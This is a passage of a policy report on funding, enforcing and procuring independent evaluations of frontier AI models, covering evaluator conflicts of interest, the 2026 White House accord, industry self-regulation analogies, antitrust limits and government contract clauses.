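AEF-1 also leaves room for competitors to influence evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work on that basis. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic has control over Goodfire, but a reader of a harsh Goodfire report on OpenAI would still want to know about the investment.

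METR's policy also includes a broader test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person contributed to the assessment, then ask whether publishing these details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". This can catch talks about a job, friendships and other ties that a checklist leaves out. But staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, which is a weakness they could address by asking a few real outsiders. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, the test also covers only the staff on an assessment, so it wouldn't reveal a problem with METR's donors.

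Recusal works well when the conflict belongs to one person. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. Two American cardiology associations are less strict and let experts with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An AI evaluator could let a former OpenAI engineer explain how OpenAI's systems work while others wrote the conclusions. But if an evaluator's main donor owns shares in the developer, the conflict affects everyone at the organisation.

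Disclosure helps outsiders judge conflicts that an evaluator can't remove, but outsiders see only what the evaluator chooses to publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for sensitive information, including information about METR's funding and its relationships with developers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since donors may want privacy and developers share trade secrets. A simple improvement would be to publish the size of every large donation and the value of free model use, even if other terms stay private.

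Having several donors reduces the power of each one. If a donor that provides a fifth of an evaluator's budget leaves, the evaluator can probably make cuts and carry on. Epoch would find it much harder to replace Coefficient. But donors that share beliefs, advisers or a source of wealth may all stop giving at once. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a large fund that had supported effective altruist causes with money from the exchange's founders shut down within days.

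### Methods and routine testing

Even generous grants are small compared with the cost of routine testing. Embedding teams at five developers might cost $25 million a year, on the rough estimate given earlier, and METR's entire spending in 2024 would have covered about a third of that. The UK's AI Security Institute spends about ten times as much a year as METR did in 2024. METR also has to compete for staff, and advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

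Grants achieve more when they fund new methods than when they fund routine testing, because a donor pays to develop a method only once. Suppose a test costs $3 million to develop and $200,000 to run on each model. If developers release 25 models a year, routine testing costs $5 million a year and exceeds the development cost in less than eight months. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit can use it without paying to build its own. Transluce also seeks donations for automated tools that governments and developers have used to study models.

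A grant for methods can also end without doing much damage, because the results remain available. Routine testing has to continue to stay useful, since last year's result is weak evidence about this year's model. Donors who like to support new ideas may lose interest after several rounds of the same test.

METR has nevertheless moved towards routine work. In 2024, it said its top priority was developing the science, ahead of running audits itself. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whole companies, which METR would combine into public reports on the industry. Its *Progress Report* (2026) told donors that periodic company assessments were much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than examining one model at release. Company assessments could also be cheaper if developers keep releasing models every few weeks.

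But METR would still have to repeat the assessments for as long as the companies keep building more capable systems, and donors would be paying for work that benefits some of the world's richest companies. FAR.AI and Apollo avoid that subsidy by charging their clients, but they then depend on clients who can leave. Without a compulsory levy, donors may still reasonably decide to pay for routine testing, because otherwise the developer would usually choose and pay its own evaluator.

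## Membership rules, publicity and peer pressure

A consortium without statutory power can press developers to act on evaluation results by setting conditions for joining, having members inspect one another, publishing scores, and suspending or expelling companies that break the rules. How well these measures work depends mostly on what a company would lose by ignoring them, which is very little under the newest agreement among American developers.

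### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

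Each company made four commitments, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
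3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Set up an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure problems get fixed.

Banks organise their risk controls similarly, so the structure is sensible. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. Some of the commitments also add little. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

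Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. He expected the pressure to come from the companies, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. "They're really going to be policing each other," he told reporters, reasoning that their companies would be at stake if something went wrong. The companies have a reason to care about each other's mistakes, since one developer's disaster could bring regulation on all of them. But the accord gives them no way to inspect a rival's controls, and a company that suspected a rival of cutting corners could do little except complain.

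The text leaves room for a later law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The administration then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the accord's first dates.

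| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, and a company that hasn't hired an auditor by January will have to explain itself to the White House. But Stan points out that the companies agreed on a deadline for hiring auditors, not for finishing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

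The White House named no auditors when it announced the dates, and neither did *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced outside evaluators, including Accenture and METR for Anthropic and Goodfire for OpenAI. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", these arrangements might satisfy it. There was no public sign by early December of whom the other four would hire.

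The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is fair, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is meant to answer it.

Judging by an earlier pledge, it will be hard to tell whether the companies comply. In February 2024, technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, promising to limit deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, later rated the signatories on eight commitments. It judged that Adobe had met four, partly met three and missed one. The ratings rest on what the companies chose to report about themselves, much of it in response to letters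 from a senator and from the Center, and nobody was responsible for checking.

### What developers do with bad findings

Publicity is the only sanction a consortium can use against both members and non-members. The best evidence on how frontier developers respond to it is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026.

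The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, of which 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a serious hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers then looked for a public response to each of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

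The study found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did little more, with some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute pass findings to companies privately, and companies have reason not to advertise every weakness they repair. But a quiet fix is of little use outside the company, because other developers can't copy it and outsiders can't check that it worked.

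A consortium could address part of this problem with a membership rule. Members would have to answer every serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days, stating what they have changed or why they have changed nothing, and then allow a retest. The Belfer Center recommends formal mechanisms of this kind, drawing on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport. The rule would cost little to run, and it would at least distinguish companies that disagree with a finding from those that would rather ignore it.

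Published scores could add pressure if buyers see them when making a choice. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades by the door. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later argued in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the fall in admissions mostly reflected the end of a salmonella outbreak. Restaurants clearly cared about their grades, but diners may not have become safer. An AI developer might similarly learn to score well without making its models much less dangerous.

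### What a company loses by leaving

Expulsion is a consortium's heaviest sanction, but it only works if losing membership would cost a developer more than following the rule. Suppose a guideline requires a developer to hold a model back for a month while it repairs a safeguard, at a cost of $60 million. Membership is worth $15 million a year, and an expelled company would stay out for three years. Even if the consortium were certain to notice a breach, breaking the rule would cost the developer $45 million, which is less than the cost of following it. If the consortium had only an even chance of noticing, the expected loss would fall to $22.5 million.

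A purely self-interested company therefore follows the guideline only if the cost of compliance, *c*, is less than the probability of getting caught, *p*, multiplied by the value of what it would lose, *V*:

*c* < *p* × *V*

A consortium can raise *p* by improving its inspections, but it has less control over *V*, because most of what could make membership valuable comes from customers, courts and governments.

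Expulsion also hurts the consortium. In the earlier example of five companies sharing a $40 million budget, expelling one would raise the others' dues from $8 million to $10 million each, and the consortium would lose access to the expelled company's unreleased models. So members may not believe a threat of expulsion. Suspension is more believable because it is easier to reverse. A suspended company could lose its vote, its right to use the consortium's seal and its early access to new tests while continuing to pay dues and submit models.

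The companies that most need watching may stay out of the consortium if its admission conditions are strict. If the conditions are loose, they may join to improve their reputation.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had trouble with loose membership conditions. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry's reputation collapsed. In 1988 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to commit to its principles and its codes of practice on areas such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Members reported their own progress. For more than a decade, no outsider checked it, and the association didn't expel companies for falling behind.

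King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had made members cleaner. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms, and weighted the emissions by toxicity. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that level. This let them compare members with similar non-members before and after the programme began.

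The companies in the programme were dirtier to begin with, relative to their size and industry. Emissions fell across the industry during the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and then do little.

A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a similar result on pollution using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for companies having chosen whether to join, and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The reason is unclear, but membership may have shielded companies from other pressure to clean up.

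But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that the programme had cut accidents by about 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Shared advice can help companies avoid losses they would bear themselves, but it seems to do much less to prevent harm to others, which companies need some outside reason to address. AI developers might likewise welcome a consortium's advice on stopping their agents from damaging the developers' own systems, but resist advice on slower harms to the public.

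At first, chemical companies had almost no reason to follow Responsible Care's rules except the industry's wish to avoid new laws. In the 2000s, the association began requiring members to get certified by outside auditors.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of peer pressure that worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, utilities with nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and paid for it through dues. Joseph Rees described its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

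INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, usually for about two weeks. The team includes staff from other utilities whose experience makes them hard to fool. It discusses its findings with the plant's managers and writes a confidential report, and INPO rates the plant on a five-point scale. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it presents them to the chief executives at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant is rated poorly must face peers who know that a badly run plant puts their own companies at risk.

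The number of unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly plants run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or fewer by the late 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also rewrote many of its rules after the accident and operators were gaining experience.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO's influence depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote the company a scathing letter calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry. The company's president soon resigned and its chairman retired. Peer pressure was apparently much more effective once a regulator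 had closed the plant and could decide when it reopened. The industry's mutual insurer added to the pressure by requiring INPO membership.

An AI consortium could copy the peer visits, the private ratings and the annual meeting more easily than the structure of the nuclear industry. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so an engineer from one company could walk through another's control room without learning anything that would hurt the host. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and they already worry that outside evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. They would probably not accept visits from a competitor's engineers, though former employees or staff from a neutral body could do some of the same work.

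Confidential ratings would also be harder to justify in AI. INPO's members were more candid because the reports were private, and the public could rely on the NRC to act if a plant was dangerous. American AI developers have no equivalent regulator, so if a consortium kept its ratings private, there might be nobody outside it to act on a bad one.

### The International Accord

Clothing brands have shown that a private agreement can be legally binding without a statute. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. The International Accord succeeded it in 2021 and has since expanded to Pakistan.

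The brands paid for inspections of their suppliers' factories through annual fees, which were based on how much they bought from Bangladesh and capped at $500,000 in the original agreement. Engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published the results. A factory that refused to make repairs could lose the business of every brand in the Accord at once, which few could survive. By 2018 the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

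The brands also had to keep buying from Bangladesh for a period and make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. If a brand failed, the unions could take the dispute to a committee with equal numbers from each side, and then to binding arbitration. National courts can enforce an arbitrator's award under a treaty that most countries have joined.

The unions used this power in 2016 to bring two cases against brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers fix hazards on time. Both cases ended in settlements. In the second, announced in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

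The Accord worked partly because the unions had a reason to enforce it. Enforcing a contract between developers alone would depend on one of them taking another to arbitration, and the developer bringing the case might worry about being next. A consortium would do better to give the right to bring a case to an organization that doesn't sell models, such as an evaluators' association or a consumer group. The contract could cover the consortium's most important promises, such as access before release and no interference with reports.

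Binding terms can put companies off joining. Walmart and Gap refused to sign the original Accord, citing the legal risk, and set up a rival scheme with other North American brands. The brands that did sign were under extraordinary public pressure after the disaster, and most of the day-to-day discipline fell on factories that depended on them. An AI developer doesn't have a handful of big customers who could all stop buying from it if a consortium told them to.

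### FINRA

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, can put a member out of business, which most consortia can't do. It writes and enforces the rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, examines and fines them, and can suspend or expel them. The source of this power matters because Hassabis took FINRA as the model for his standards body.

Congress made membership compulsory for brokers in stages. A 1938 law allowed them to form associations that would regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. Joining was voluntary, but members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so staying out was expensive. From 1965, brokers that didn't join FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, came under direct SEC regulation. Congress ended that alternative in 1983. A firm that deals with the public must now generally belong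 to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to brokers in general, so a firm it expels can't legally carry on the business.

FINRA's members fund it through fees based on their revenue, trading and number of registered staff. Its annual budget is more than $1 billion. A firm can't withhold its fees without losing the right to trade, even if it resents its examiner. FINRA says it keeps fines out of its ordinary operating budget, since examiners who depended on fines for their pay would have a reason to find violations. Its by-laws give public members more seats on the board than industry members.

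The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments, and this supervision is part of what makes the arrangement legal. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In that court's view, a private body with the power to close a company needs government supervision.

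Even with this backing, discipline in the industry is patchy. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined the records of about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a customer dispute that ended in a settlement. Roughly half of the advisers found to have committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs joined another financial firm within a year.

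An AI standards body with FINRA's structure but no compulsory membership would be more like the brokers' association in its early decades, when firms could decline to join, than like FINRA today. Hassabis seems to accept this, since he wants passing the tests to become a condition of release. Until then, Google or OpenAI could keep selling models even if the body expelled them.

### The antitrust limit

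Developers could try to give their rules more force by agreeing to punish anyone who broke them. They might refuse to share research with a rule-breaker or lobby cloud companies to cut it off. They might also agree to delay new models until the tests were finished. US antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that lose business because of such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

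Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that it was right to forbid its members to compete on price because doing so would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A group of developers that agreed to slow down for safety would have to explain why its case was different. It could argue that it was setting a product standard, which courts treat more leniently, rather than limiting supply. A shared rule that every model must pass a certain test fits that description fairly well, but a shared promise to release nothing for six months fits it badly.

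Regulators also have reason to suspect that companies will use safety cooperation as cover. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers had agreed to share their patents, so none of them would gain an advantage by moving first. They settled without admitting guilt and agreed to stop.

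The Supreme Court's ruling in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) matters most to a body that writes guidelines. The society's safety codes for boilers are voluntary, but 46 states had adopted the boiler code into law. Part of the code covered devices that cut off a boiler's fuel if the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a small company, Hydrolevel, began to win customers with a version that had a time delay.

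A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the society's committee on that part of the code. He and other company officials met the committee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, and helped plan a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, whose reply, sent on the society's letterhead, implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

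The society said it knew nothing of the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court still held it liable, by six votes to three, because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. The majority reasoned that liability would give the society a reason to watch its volunteers more carefully.

An AI consortium would face the same danger if, for example, a Google employee on one of its committees wrote an opinion that a small competitor's open model failed the consortium's guidelines. The risk would grow as the guidelines gained force, because such an opinion would cost the competitor more sales. The obvious precautions are to keep companies' staff out of decisions about rivals, have more than one person review each interpretation, publish the reasons and offer an appeal. These would make the consortium slower and more dependent on independent experts, and there are few of them.

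Expulsion is not automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court said that courts should usually weigh an expulsion's effects on competition unless the group has market power or controls something that rivals need to compete. A voluntary AI consortium could therefore probably expel a member that refused tests, provided it had a clear rule and applied it evenly. The legal risk would be greater if customers would buy only from members, because a court would look most closely at expulsions that do serious harm to the expelled company.

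In 2004, Congress gave standards bodies some protection under antitrust law. The law requires courts to weigh the benefits of standard-setting against its harm to competition, and limits damages to actual losses for bodies that notify the government of their work. It doesn't protect the companies that take part, and it doesn't cover agreements on prices or on dividing up markets.

The White House accord doesn't exempt developers from antitrust law, since a president's signature on a voluntary pledge can't override a statute, but it does give them some practical comfort. The FTC enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, and its chairman helps lead the task force that set the companies' deadlines. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to work on safety standards, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the task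 force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum. It would be awkward for the FTC to sue over meetings its chairman had encouraged. But state attorneys general and private companies could still sue, and Cohere's chief executive has already used the word "cartel". A later administration might also take a different view.

Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by agreeing on tests and letting each company decide how to respond to the results. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a specific plan. That would cover shared evaluations more easily than the coordinated slowdown Hassabis had in mind. A slowdown would probably require an exemption from Congress, like the one it granted brokers in 1938, or a government order to delay.

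## Procurement: making guidelines a condition of sale

A customer can press a developer harder than a consortium can, by refusing to buy a model unless the developer has followed the consortium's guideline. A customer that decides this alone also runs little antitrust risk, because it isn't making an agreement with a competitor. The customer can enforce the condition through the contract, and Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, count purchasing among the market mechanisms that have their own means of enforcement.

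### How a guideline becomes a contract term

A guideline becomes binding on a seller in five steps:

1. The buyer names the guideline, with its version number, in the tender, the document that invites suppliers to bid.
2. Bidders submit evidence that their model meets the guideline, and the buyer rejects or marks down those that can't.
3. The buyer writes the requirement into the contract, along with a right to test the model itself.
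4. The buyer checks the model on delivery and after each major update.
5. If the model fails and the supplier doesn't fix it in time, the buyer withholds payment or ends the contract.

The supplier must follow the guideline because its contract requires it, and a court would treat a violation like any other breach of contract. The guideline stays voluntary for everyone else.

Wording matters a great deal here. A guideline that tells developers to "consider" outside testing is useless in a contract, because nobody could prove a breach. A usable requirement might read:

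> Before delivery, and within 30 days of any major update, the supplier shall provide a report of tests that an evaluator the supplier does not control has run on the delivered model under version 2 of the named guideline. The buyer may repeat any test. If the supplier does not correct a serious failure within 30 days, the buyer may withhold a fifth of the supplier's fees and, after a further 30 days, terminate the contract.

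Good evidence would be a report that includes the exact model version, the tools and prompts the evaluator used, the failures, who paid, and what the developer removed. A seal could save the buyer some reading if it covered the same model and the same tests. A benchmark score without a method or a report on last year's model would not be enough. Specifying the guideline's version number in the contract protects the supplier if the consortium rewrites the guideline partway through, but it also means the buyer has to update old contracts as testing improves.

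In the earlier example, a developer risked $45 million of membership benefits by breaking a guideline that would cost $60 million to follow. Suppose it also has a three-year government contract that earns it $50 million a year in profit. With an even chance of getting caught, its expected loss on the contract alone is $75 million, so following the guideline is now cheaper.

Under the sample requirement, the supplier would still choose and pay the evaluator. To avoid the company-pays model, a buyer would have to appoint the evaluator itself or require one assigned by a pooled fund.

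### The US federal route

American law already favours guidelines from outside the government. In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress told federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to apply the law in Circular A-119, and the latest revision (OMB, 2016) keeps a strong preference for such standards over ones that agencies write themselves, in purchasing as well as regulation. Agencies also have to report when they use a government standard in place of a consensus one, and NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) collects those reports.

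To qualify for this preference under the circular, a consortium must be open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures and hear appeals. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might fail the balance requirement if its three founders controlled it. Agencies could still use its guidelines, because the circular allows other private standards where they suit the purpose better. The circular also treats a supplier's own declaration and outside certification equally, so it does little to encourage independent tests.

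OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gives agencies more specific instructions for buying AI. It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, but excludes national security systems and common commercial products with some AI inside, such as ordinary word processors. It encourages agencies to test products in realistic conditions before buying and to write contracts around measurable performance.

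Ho, Martin and Kasing Tagal (2026) explain in *The Law of Evaluation* that the same memorandum requires contracts to support continued monitoring and regular independent evaluation, and bans terms that stop an agency from disclosing test results internally. They want OMB to clarify that "internally" includes outside evaluators working for the agency. Otherwise, a consortium might be unable to see the results even if the agency wanted its help.

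Ho and colleagues argue that agencies already had much of this authority. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, lets agencies demand a trial of a new product before committing to a full purchase. It also requires them to check that what they buy meets the contract, and requires suppliers to keep evidence of quality. An agency therefore doesn't need a new law to keep testing a model after buying it. Agencies are replacing parts of the rulebook with interim text, as the Department of Commerce (2025) has done, so some details may change.

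Agencies often use this authority badly. Ho and colleagues describe a system that US Customs and Border Protection uses to pick out suspicious travellers and cargo. The Department of Homeland Security reported that the system had beaten its target on every performance measure. Those measures included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not accuracy or false alarms.

The newer of OMB's two memoranda on buying AI is about political bias. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out an order by President Trump that language models sold to the government must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies have to ask each seller for four things:

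- its policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which is a document describing how the developer trained and tested the product
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad answers

An agency that wants more can ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests. OMB doesn't name a testing standard or require an outside evaluator. Its memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

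The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, has gone further with a standard clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated tests of a model for safety, truthfulness and bias, and suspend its use at any time. The supplier has seven days to report a change that substantially weakens the model's safeguards. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier probably couldn't rely on terms that ban testing. A consortium's guideline would fit this clause quite easily, since the government could use the consortium's tests for its own assessments.

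The government's 2026 testing framework for frontier models is separate from these purchasing rules. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary, classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government access to sufficiently capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the head of the National Security Agency both set the capability threshold and decide which models cross it, and recommends adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres.

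Agencies could make participation in the framework a condition of sale, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept it. But classified tests are awkward to put in a public tender, because bidders can't see what they would have to pass. A consortium's published guideline would be easier to use, with the classified tests as an extra check on the most capable models.

### False statements of compliance

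Ending a contract is a mild penalty if the supplier has already collected most of the money. The False Claims Act can make lying about compliance far more expensive. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%.

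Cybersecurity shows how procurement can give a guideline force. NIST publishes security controls that are not binding by themselves, but the Pentagon requires contractors that handle sensitive information to follow them. In January 2021, a defence contractor called MORSECORP scored its own compliance at 104 out of 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was minus 142. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

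An AI developer that falsely told an agency it had completed a consortium's tests could face a similar case. The government or the whistleblower would have to show that the false statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. In its memorandum on bias, OMB tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment, though it doesn't mention the False Claims Act. Such a label would help show materiality, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that it isn't decisive. The Court also held that if the government pays in full despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material.

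The government may already be weakening its own position in this way. Civil society groups warned OMB that xAI's model Grok broke the neutrality rule, citing its claims about "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust-denial arguments. Agencies expanded their use of Grok anyway, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). Hickok runs one of the groups that complained. If the government later sued a developer over the same rule, the developer could cite the government's use of Grok as evidence that officials had never taken the rule seriously.

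### A city and another country

Smaller governments often lack the bargaining power to set their own conditions. San Antonio, Texas, ran nearly 30 trials of AI products, including cameras and chatbots for residents. Royall, the official who led them, recalls in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025) that some image classifiers trained on closed campuses in the Midwest failed on San Antonio's streets. The trials gave the city good evidence about what to demand, but when Royall's team added responsible AI requirements to larger purchases, it found the city had too little leverage over suppliers.

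Royall proposes cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy through one contract. American cities and states already do this for purchases ranging from staplers to cloud services. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, has begun drafting shared AI contracts and collecting information from suppliers. A supplier that would ignore one city's testing requirement might accept it if fifty cities imposed it. The cities would first have to agree on the requirement, and a guideline from a trusted consortium could spare them much of that debate.

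Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments that license a proprietary system to keep the right to access and test it, and to have outsiders test it, for audits, investigations and court cases. This protects against the most basic problem, a contract that forbids scrutiny. But the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, so it has little to do with the dangerous abilities of frontier models.

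### Banks, hospitals and cloud customers

Private buyers can also set conditions, but many don't try. Ho and colleagues describe an American law school that was about to license a new AI product. The contract would have banned the school from any "test or review", even though the school had its own experts on AI governance. The supplier dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, which suggests that some of these terms survive mainly because customers don't object.

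Banks have more reason to object because their regulators hold them responsible for what they buy. American regulators told banks in 2011 to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. Since January 2025, the EU has required banks' contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include rights of inspection and audit. A bank could partly satisfy such rules by asking AI suppliers for tests under a consortium's guideline. It would then be passing its regulator's pressure on to the supplier, though a small bank might still struggle to get a frontier developer to negotiate.

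Hospitals show what can happen when buyers rely on the seller's figures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool from Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the tool on more than 27,000 patients. It scored 0.63 and missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Epic overhauled the tool the following year. The hospitals could have asked for an independent test before buying.

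Most businesses that use frontier models through a cloud service accept standard terms. The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google are better placed to set conditions, because each sells models from several developers and could refuse to list an untested one. But they have reasons to be lenient. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, and Google would be judging its own models alongside its competitors'.

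### The payment-card standard

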